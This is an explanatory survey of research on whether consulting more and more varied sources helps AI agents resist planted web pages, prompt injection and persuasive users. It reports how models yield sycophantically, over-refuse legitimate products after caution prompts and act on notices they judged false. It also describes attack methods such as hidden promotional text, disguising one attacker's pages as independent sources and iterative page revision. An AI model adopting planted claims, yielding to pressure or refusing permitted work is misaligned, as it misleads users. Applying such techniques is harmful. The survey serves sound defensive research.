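# Do diverse sources make AI agents more or less resistant to adversarial persuasion?

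## What does it mean for an AI agent to resist persuasion?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, reading pages or using software, to complete a task. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom have a stake in its answer. Adversarial persuasion is the attempt to make a model state something false, or do something its user never asked for, by writing or altering material it will read. Whether consulting more sources, and more varied ones, helps an agent depends a lot on how one defines "source" and "resistance".

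Suppose a shopper asks an agent which smart bracelet to buy. The agent searches the web and reads ten results. Nine are ordinary reviews and shop pages, but the tenth was written by an attacker and praises a bracelet that does not exist. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a televised consumer-protection investigation in China in March 2026. Fabricated expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for a fictional fitness tracker, "Apollo-9", appeared online, and several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

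In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory setting whether planted search results could mislead agents. They gave agents 44 questions about health, finance, legal services and consumer technology, and let them search a stored copy of real Google results, up to ten at a time. Then they replaced the top result, or the top three, with planted documents, which are pages an attacker writes or alters to mislead a model that reads them. Across 13 models, the share of attacks that ended with the agent recommending the attacker's product or service ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

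How much an agent reads depends on its design. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to the question, typically once and from a curated collection, and the model answers from them. A deep-research agent runs many searches, collects evidence and writes a cited report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of search rounds at tens to hundreds. It also notes that these agents base their next queries on what they have already read, so a page found early can determine which pages they find later. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the question, then revise over several rounds, using one another's answers as sources.

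### Claims and instructions

The planted review is only one way to manipulate the model. Pressure can also come from the user, as when the shopper has seen an advertisement and keeps insisting that Apollo-9 is the best bracelet on the market. Or the page might contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model will obey it as an instruction, such as a line asking AI assistants to rank Apollo-9 first. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish false claims, poisoned evidence and injected instructions in their survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, and they add errors that one step of an automated workflow passes to the next.

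Users can pressure a model without giving it any evidence. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) staged medical conversations in which the model began with a correct diagnosis. By the third turn, GPT-4o (now an old model) had dropped 16.2% of its correct diagnoses when the user just kept asking it to check its answer, and 96.2% when the user spoke as a chief of medicine. Even identical information can have a different effect depending on who supplies it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models a helpful note, sometimes labelled as a reference and sometimes phrased as the user's opinion. All four corrected their mistakes less often when the note was phrased as opinion. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did so 53.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% when the note was labelled as a reference.

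The insistent shopper and the false review both make claims that other sources can contradict. A page showing that no company makes Apollo-9 bears directly on both, though the model may weigh it badly. An injected instruction is neither true nor false, so nine honest reviews can't contradict it. To resist it, the model has to treat the text of a web page as material to examine, with no authority to give orders. Reading more reviews doesn't make the model do this, and each additional page is another place where an instruction could appear.

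Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from persuasion when the injected instruction aims at a conclusion. If the text asks for the Apollo-9 bracelet to come first, honest reviews still give the model reasons to put something else first. If the text asks the agent to send the user's files somewhere, the reviews are irrelevant. Luo and colleagues tested the first kind of instruction by adding a sentence to each of three promotional pages asking for the promoted product to come first. The product won in 5.0% of runs on well-covered topics and 1.0% on thinly covered ones, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate with no attack.

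For recommendations, false claims may well be a larger danger than commands. Chen and colleagues hid text promoting a target product in parts of a web page that human visitors do not see, written once as a command to the agent and once as third-person pseudo-evidence. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 2.3% of cases after the command and 18.2% after the pseudo-evidence. Both versions had little effect on the other twelve models. A defence that looks for commands would not have detected the pseudo-evidence.

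### What counts as a diverse source

"Diverse sources" can mean several things, and an agent can have one of them without the others. Sometimes it means more documents, such as ten pages instead of one. More documents help by diluting a false source among sound ones, so they help only to the extent that the added documents are sound.

"Diverse sources" sometimes means documents of independent origin, whose errors do not come from a shared source. Ten pages that copy one press release are hardly more evidence than one page. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described the danger in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报 on the trade in planted recommendations. Lian said that when a claim is heavily repeated, neatly formatted and seemingly backed by many sources, a model more easily turns it into an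 answer that looks like consensus. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Extra copies of one institutional-looking page made almost no difference, but when a single attacker disguised pages as different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum, the attacker's success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The appearance of variety is easy to fake. Provenance, meaning where a piece of information came from and the evidence for that origin, would settle whether sources are independent.

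"Diverse sources" sometimes means different models. Two models may have different training and different weaknesses, and the spread from 0.0% to 31.4% suggests that the differences can be large. But if both accept the same Apollo-9 review, they share its error. They can also share errors without an attacker if they learned from much the same text. A second model's opinion is therefore only partly independent, and its vote adds more information when its errors are less correlated with the first model's.

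### Exposure and adoption

For a planted page to succeed, it has to reach the model, and the model has to rely on it. Luo and colleagues credit this pair of conditions to PoisonedRAG, an attack on retrieval systems. The usual names are exposure, for whether planted material reaches the model at all, and adoption, for the model endorsing or relying on that material once it has read it. Together they give

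P(success) = P(exposure) × P(adoption given exposure).

The equation is exact only if the model would never produce the attacker's answer on its own. Testing with invented products helps meet this condition, because a model is unlikely to recommend Apollo-9 unless it has read about it.

Adding sources can make an agent more likely to see a planted page but less likely to adopt its claim. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one search has a 30% chance of returning the planted page, and that a model that reads the page adopts its claim half the time. The attacker then succeeds in 15% of cases. Three searches, each with the same independent chance, raise exposure to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the adoption rate stayed at one half, the attacker's success rate would more than double, to 33%. The adoption rate would have to fall below about 23% for the extra searches to bring the attacker's success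 rate under the original 15%. It might fall that far, since the agent has more honest pages to compare with the planted one, but this is not guaranteed.

Bi and colleagues have some evidence that agents adopt planted claims less often when they search repeatedly. Using two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, they compared an agent that searched and opened pages over several rounds with one that received the top pages from a single search. The searching agent endorsed fake brands less often, even though repeated searching can bring in more planted pages. The difference remained when they counted only the questions on which both agents had encountered planted material, so missing that material cannot fully explain it.

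The two factors, exposure and adoption, can also differ greatly in size. In Luo and colleagues' test environment, agents read promotional pages for an inferior product in every run, but made it their top pick in none of the runs on well-covered topics and 6% of those on thinly covered ones. Consumer chatbots look closer to the opposite case, with low exposure and high adoption. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports tests in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper away. The 57% probably overstates adoption, because it leaves out any risky sites that the chatbot read but didn't mention.

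Most experiments reduce all this to an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's answer or does what the attacker wants. These rates are hard to compare across studies. Chen and colleagues made sure that the planted page would appear in the agent's first search, so their rate measures almost nothing but adoption and gives little idea of how often an attacker would get a page into the top ten. Studies also define success differently. Bi and colleagues count a lukewarm "worth considering" as an endorsement, while Luo and colleagues require the top pick. Luo and colleagues found more than ten incompatible measures of success in 34 studies.

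Resistance also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) let an automated attacker repeatedly revise one page in an otherwise unchanged set, and it put its target first in 62 of 124 trials on two Claude models. A low success rate for a single fixed attempt doesn't rule out a higher one for repeated revisions. Failed attacks can also shift an answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 15.0% of failed attacks of their most elaborate type moved it by 0.3 or more.

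### Resistance and openness to correction

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. A model that ignores every user and every document would get a perfect score on this measure, but it would be useless, because agents are given things to read in case their first answer is wrong or out of date.

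*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests for two failures, gullibility and stubbornness. A simulated user argues over three turns for a wrong answer if the model started with a correct one, and for the right answer if it started with a wrong one. On questions of professional knowledge, GPT-4o gave up 51.1% of its correct answers and fixed 85.3% of its wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 96.7% and 98.7%. Both models are old, but the contrast is still useful. Llama accepted nearly every correction because it agrees with nearly anything. The gap between the two rates, 34 points for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama, is a rough guide to how well each model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, which neither rate shows alone.

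Ma and colleagues propose two similar measures. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects without evidence. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when it receives relevant evidence. A good agent scores low on yielding and high on updating, and extra sources help only if they improve one score without worsening the other.

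Training a model only to hold firm often makes it less willing to accept valid corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold its ground, its yielding on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but its updating fell by 53.7. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, though, the same kind of training cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6. Xiao and colleagues found a milder trade-off in their medical tests. Models trained with the method that best kept them firm accepted 59.7% of valid corrections, while those trained with the method of Tan and colleagues accepted 98.0%. On a combined score that also required withstanding empty pressure, the firmer models scored 90.0% and the others 35.7%. Which method is better depends on how often the person objecting is right.

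Web-search agents that resist false claims can also reject true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect record in Chen and colleagues' main test. But in a small side test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent framework, it gave no useful answer to any of ten questions even with no attack under way, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly under the same conditions, but recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten once planted pages appeared. Claude did not reject legitimate products in smaller checks on other software, so the problem may be narrow.

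Prompts that urge caution can make agents less useful more generally. Bi and colleagues tried one on ten models and judged every model's answers under attack less useful with it, though sometimes only slightly. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a similar prompt cut the attacker's success rate from 20.0% to 8.8% on the attack that had worked best without it. With no attacker present, the prompt also cut correct recommendations from 100% to 86.2%, mostly because the agents sometimes named no top pick.

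## When should more sources help in theory?

Suppose each page an agent reads has a 5% chance of containing a planted falsehood. Reading five pages instead of one could make the agent more than four times as likely to go wrong, or about forty times less likely, depending on how many pages with falsehoods it takes to mislead it.

If one bad page is enough, the agent is safe only when every page is sound. Call the chance of a bad page q and the number of pages k. When the pages are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − q)^k, so the risk is

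1 − (1 − q)^k.

For q = 5% and k = 5, this is 22.6%, and it approaches 100% as k grows. The same formula gives exposure, which equals risk for an agent that obeys any injected instruction it reads.

If most of the pages have to be bad, then at least three of the five must be bad at once. The risk is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵,

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five bad pages. For q = 5% the sum is about 0.12%, and with larger reading lists it gets smaller still. This describes an agent that compares factual claims and goes with the majority. Isolate-then-aggregate defences, which make a model answer from each document separately and then take a vote, try to turn an agent into one of this kind.

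Most agents probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Their risk depends on whether a longer reading list raises the number of bad pages needed to mislead them. If each page has a 5% chance of being bad and two bad pages are always enough, the risk grows from 2.3% at five pages to 8.6% at ten and 26.4% at twenty. If it always takes a third of the pages, the risk tends towards zero as the list grows, because bad pages will rarely fill a third of a long list. Gemini 3 Flash can go wrong when much less than a majority of its pages are bad, since three disguised pages usually misled it in the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues.

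### The Condorcet jury theorem

The optimistic calculation is a case of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half. For example, three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

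Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why one half is the dividing line. They can change the result only when the majority is a single vote, and only if both vote against it. When the margin is one vote, the other votes cancel out, and the remaining vote is right with probability p. The new voters then turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right result into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first change is more likely than the second exactly when p is above one half.

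On many subjects, it is reasonable to assume that a page is right more often than wrong, but not for the fictional Apollo-9 tracker, because hardly anyone except its promoters had a reason to write about it. An agent that reads twenty pages about such a product and follows the majority is more likely to be wrong than one that reads a single page.

Independence is harder to secure. A debate in which mixed models read one another's answers removes it by design, and contagion models describe how far an error can spread between agents. But voters can also make the same error without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension, and that the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible results from unjustified premises. For example, misleading evidence affects everyone who relies on it. One can restore independence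 by looking only at cases with the same evidence, but when that evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Copies and coordinated pages

A simple way to model shared evidence is to suppose that with probability c all five pages copy one original, and that otherwise they are independent. Five copies of a bad original are all bad, so a majority of them protects the agent no better than one page would. The risk under majority rule becomes

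cq + (1 − c) × 0.12%.

For c = 0.5, this is about 2.6%, roughly 22 times the risk with independent pages. Adding pages can't reduce it below cq, which is 2.5% here, so five pages already provide nearly all the protection available.

| Pages read (q = 5%) | One bad page is enough | Most pages must be bad | Most must be bad, and half the time all copy one original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
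| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 37.0% | 0.003% | 2.5% |

Copying lowers the risk when one bad page is enough to mislead the agent. Five copies of one page carry one chance of a falsehood instead of five, so the risk drops from 22.6% without copying to 13.8% at c = 0.5. Under majority rule, copying does less harm when each page has a separate chance of copying the original. A large enough collection will then outvote a bad original as long as that chance stays below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 47% when p is 95%.

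Both calculations treat bad pages as accidents, but an attacker writes pages to support one another, aims them at the same question, and decides how many there will be. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker picks one question in a hundred and gets three bad pages into the five the agent reads. Across all questions, only 0.6% of pages are bad. If they were scattered independently, the chance of a bad majority on a given question would be about 0.0002%. The actual chance is 1%, because the bad pages are concentrated on the questions the attacker picked.

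Against an attacker, majority rule is better measured by the effort an attack takes than by a probability. The attacker has to place three pages where one would have been enough. Reading more pages makes the attack harder only if the extra pages are harder to place than the earlier ones, and for an obscure product they may be easy to place.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

The same arithmetic applies to consulting several models, except that the overlap comes from their training instead of a copied original. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 12.7%, respectively.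 Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

Comparing the models' overlap in wrong answers with random choice overstates how similar the models are, because exam questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest. But the cause of the overlap matters little to a user who hopes that one model will catch another's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer.

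Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the jury theorem on nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes and puts a ceiling of about 2.6 on a panel of any size. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same ability would have scored about 94%.

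Ambiguous sentences, where the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most annotators rejected, probably don't fully explain this result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes, while human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 by a rougher estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found highly correlated errors in forecasting. The average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77 across 568 questions. Earlier work on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but it used other questions.

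Choosing a second model from another developer helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all crossed company lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between those errors. Both accept the same false claim with probability

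p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, they would both accept 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues applied this to 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9% of false claims) as when they came from the same one (9.8%), and with another type of classifier the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest came from how often each model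 was wrong on its own. The joint error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a user who wants a second opinion would do better to choose an accurate model than just one from a different family.

### Is agreement a sign of truth?

Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. If the models had been independent, with the accuracy Kohli measured, a unanimous answer would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Agreement was therefore evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

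Agreement can be weaker evidence than that when all the votes come from one model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1 (now old), was also the most consistent. On most questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

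Ding also ran a small check on models from different companies, using 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of them and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those. Their general preferences for particular answer letters would predict about five. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the overlap for Claude Opus 4.7 was too small to rule out chance. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make correct models look as if they shared an error.

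The same doubt applies to subjective tasks. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes three models that labelled what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the consensus of two human raters at only 0.52 to 0.60. The raters had agreed with each other at about 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so the models may not have been unusually bad at the task. But the models' agreement with one another made the task look much easier than it was.

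Agreement between models can also look like better evidence than it is. Models may agree on a forecasting question because its answer was in their training data, and such agreement is a poor guide to how reliable their agreement would be on a new claim. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that groups of models can outperform individuals at forecasting, but that an apparent gap of 35.8% between leading and small models shrank to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended.

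### Where errors differ

Shared errors limit the benefit of diversity, but diversity still helps when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems without seeing one another's answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. Models that get a maths problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so agreement suggests that an answer is right. Asking one model repeatedly helps less because its errors are more alike. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 across families. On 30 harder competition problems, the four-model panel scored 70.0%, while a vote over 32 attempts by a single model scored 43.3%.

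Unanimous panels were right less often outside mathematics, at 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These two figures may be too low, because something in Liu's set-up seems to have lowered the models' scores. Liu's panel got only 45.8% of its MMLU-Pro questions right overall, but one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% on a sample of the same test in Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

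Josef Chen found that all 67 models in a pool missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. Chen models this much like the copied pages above. With probability π, every model fails a question, and otherwise each of m models fails independently with probability α. The chance that all fail is π + (1 − π)α^m, which falls towards π rather than zero as the pool grows. This doesn't contradict Liu's results, because models can all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement is then at least a warning.

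Diversity can also reduce accuracy if it brings in weaker models. Josef Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models, and on the harder test the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. But among models of similar ability, mixed trios beat three attempts by the best model by about 2.7 points. The advantage was smaller on maths, where it could have been due to chance.

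In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) show that one can choose models for the kind of diversity that helps. They compared 38 models by how well pairs of their responses compress together, which indicates how much structure the responses share beyond their length and the characters they use. They then picked groups of five models with little structure in common and had them vote on answers across ten benchmarks. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability, and they gave slightly more right answers. The gain is modest, but choosing the groups required no knowledge of which questions the models would get wrong.

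None of these tests had an attacker. A diverse panel is useful because its members tend to make different mistakes, and an attacker can lead them all to make the same one. In Liu's model, each member that errs gives one particular wrong answer with probability s, so the chance that all M members give that answer is s^M times the chance that they all err. If s is 0.3, four models that are all wrong agree on that answer 0.8% of the time. But if they are wrong because they all believed the same planted page, s is close to 1, and their shared error looks like a confident consensus. Having each model read different pages would lower that risk, unless the attacker had written those pages too.

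## Does looking things up help a model resist a persuasive user?

If added sources help a model resist any kind of persuasion, they should help against a user who argues for a false claim. Unlike an attacker who plants web pages, the user usually can't change what a search returns. A model that can check the claim doesn't have to choose between its own memory and the user's confidence.

### How far models yield to argument alone

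When a model has no sources, how often it gives in depends mostly on how hard the user's claim is to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 200 questions, without a search tool or extended reasoning. After the model answered, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, sometimes just repeating it and sometimes adding, for example, an appeal to authority or a show of despair. The models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. On logic puzzles where it took at least four clues to refute that answer, the rate was 29.7%, rising to 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. Each of these puzzles also had an easier version with the same list of clues, in which a single clue refuted the user's answer, and there the rate was 6.4%.

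Few of these concessions were on puzzles the model could reliably solve. Yang and colleagues checked how often each model solved the same puzzle in other conversations, before any pressure from the user. On hard puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they could rarely or never solve it. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly every hard puzzle and never adopted the user's answer. With less reasoning, they had adopted it 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively.

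This is encouraging for search, because reasoning gave the model an answer to the puzzles that didn't come from the user, and a lookup might do the same for an obscure fact. But a search result can mislead a model in a way that a valid deduction can't. Search also has less to offer on questions with no right answer, such as personal choices. When the user pushed a personal choice, the models endorsed it 77.0% of the time.

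The user's rhetoric hardly mattered in these conversations. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, emotional appeals 13.2% and fallacies 12.9%. Of the lasting concessions, 84% first appeared right after the first push. Rhetoric may matter more in other settings. In medical tests by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o gave in far more often to a chief of medicine than to a user who only asked it to check. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) also reports that, for models that read both images and text, the form of pressure mattered more than its strength.

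Older and smaller models can be much easier to persuade, even on fairly clear questions. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models over four turns, using misleading arguments that GPT-4o wrote about 1,236 yes-or-no questions. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o-mini gave up correct answers on 16% of the general-knowledge questions and 57% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B did so on more than 95% of the questions in each category, usually at the first attempt.

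A user can change some of a model's answers without offering an argument. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user asserted the opposite verdict, 13% to 27.5% of answers went from right to wrong, depending on the model. On average, 19.4% went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which implies that accuracy fell by about 13 points. Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points, so these rates are only a rough guide.

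Persuaders succeed most often when they can repeatedly restart the conversation. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, Cai (2026) argues that a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing to stay consistent, which makes it look more robust than it is. Cai therefore gave an automated persuader up to eight attempts at each of 50 factual questions, each in a new conversation where the target model had no memory of the others. The target, DeepSeek-Chat, gave the false answer at least once on 45 to 48 questions, depending on the persuader's method.

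The success rate of 90% to 96% overstates how easily the target was persuaded, because one success in eight attempts was enough. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 33% chance per attempt would produce the 96%. The best and worst methods were only three questions apart. DeepSeek-Chat served as persuader, target and judge. As judge, it classed 15% to 21% of the successful attempts as the target following instructions without accepting the claim. The true share may be higher, since one of the attempts it counted as persuasion had redefined the category that the question asked about. Cai didn't test a target that kept its memory between attempts, so it isn't clear how much the fresh starts contributed.

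Cai's result is compatible with the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found on established facts. Yang's scripted users had one conversation and offered no real evidence, while Cai's persuader could invent evidence and try again.

### Does evidence outweigh the user?

A lookup can help only if the model gives its result more weight than the user's word. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, added a statement supporting a wrong option, and varied its source. The models followed an expert or a reference work far more often than the user, and a lookup tool's result was especially persuasive. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

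The models also followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This suggests that they treated the user's claim as evidence and were not just pleasing the user. If so, better evidence should outweigh the claim.

However, when the user said that a lookup tool had returned the wrong answer, most models followed it almost as often as when they had called the tool themselves. A persuasive user may therefore be able to mislead a model just by claiming to have run a search. The model is protected only if it runs its own search and gives the result more weight than the user's claim.

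The second problem is that a model that relies on sources may rely on the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues ran another test in which half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from the user and 98% from sources described as trustworthy, so it must have accepted nearly every wrong answer from those sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% from the user and 27% from the sources, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the sources' correct answers. A search tool would probably make Sonnet 5 about as reliable as its search results, while Opus 5 might ignore many of the good ones. Prompts that told the models to resist the user didn't solve this, because they also made the models less likely to follow the source.

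### What search adds

A few experiments come close to changing only a model's access to information. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, all now old, by having them rate claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. It scored their agreement with PolitiFact from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives each of the six verdicts equal weight. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 0.50 and 0.35 higher than their plain versions, respectively.

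OpenAI released those search versions as separate models, so they may have differed in more than search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash allowed a cleaner comparison because the same model could run with search on or off. It did worse with search on, but it cited a web page in only 14 of about 6,100 answers, so it may hardly have used search.

Hand-picked evidence helped much more. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave each model the three, six or nine that best matched the claim. The best score rose to 0.90, and even the search version of GPT-4o gained another 0.16. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the summary of the article about the claim, which was among the top three 96% of the time. Going from three summaries to nine made almost no difference. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer the models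 were scored against. The experiment therefore shows that models will use a trusted verdict, which is easier than weighing conflicting evidence.

Search helps most clearly with news that is too recent to be in a model's training data. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. On the US and Canadian questions, the same models were right 89% to 97% of the time with search and 51% to 61% without it. The multiple-choice format probably raised these scores somewhat, since accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points in a one-day check without answer options.

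Search also exposes a model to sources that disagree. When Suzgun and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro how many people had watched the Super Bowl half-time show, it found figures from about 125 million to 135 million and chose the highest, whereas the BBC had reported 125 million.

These fact-checking and news tests didn't include a user arguing for the wrong answer, and the persuasion studies didn't give the model a search tool that could find the right one. No study has yet had the same user press the same model with search on and then off. The closest substitute is a test in which a user states something false in passing and then asks a question about it.

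### Questions with a false premise

Suzgun and colleagues wrote such questions by altering one detail of a real news story. In one, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, but it was his father who had died. They gave 100 of these questions, all in English, to four chatbots that had search turned on. The chatbots scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days, but 19% to 70% on the altered ones.

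A chatbot had to choose a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", to be marked correct. The researchers separately recorded how often the chatbot flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false detail | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
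| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The strict scoring probably explains part of the fall. On at least 32 of the 100 questions, Claude noticed the false detail but still chose an option that counted as wrong. Some of those answers may have been sensible. A chatbot that pointed out the mix-up about the Jacksons and then gave the father's birth name would have helped the user but scored nothing. The scoring may also have credited chatbots that missed the false detail. Grok chose the correct option at least 11 times without flagging anything, and a chatbot might choose "Insufficient information" just because its search had failed.

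The share of false details that a chatbot flagged is therefore a better measure of resistance. By that measure, the four chatbots failed to flag the user's false claim between 20% and 64% of the time, even though they could look it up. All four date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Recognizing a falsehood doesn't always stop a model from acting on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices, including bogus requests for payment. Each model rated a notice's credibility, and then a user asked it to do what the notice said. The models took the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most recent of the five, had the lowest rate. Harmful actions rose by 15 points on average when the researchers left out the rating step, so asking a model to judge a claim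 first does help. But a search that only raises doubts may not be enough when the user asks the model to act.

### Does the question steer the search?

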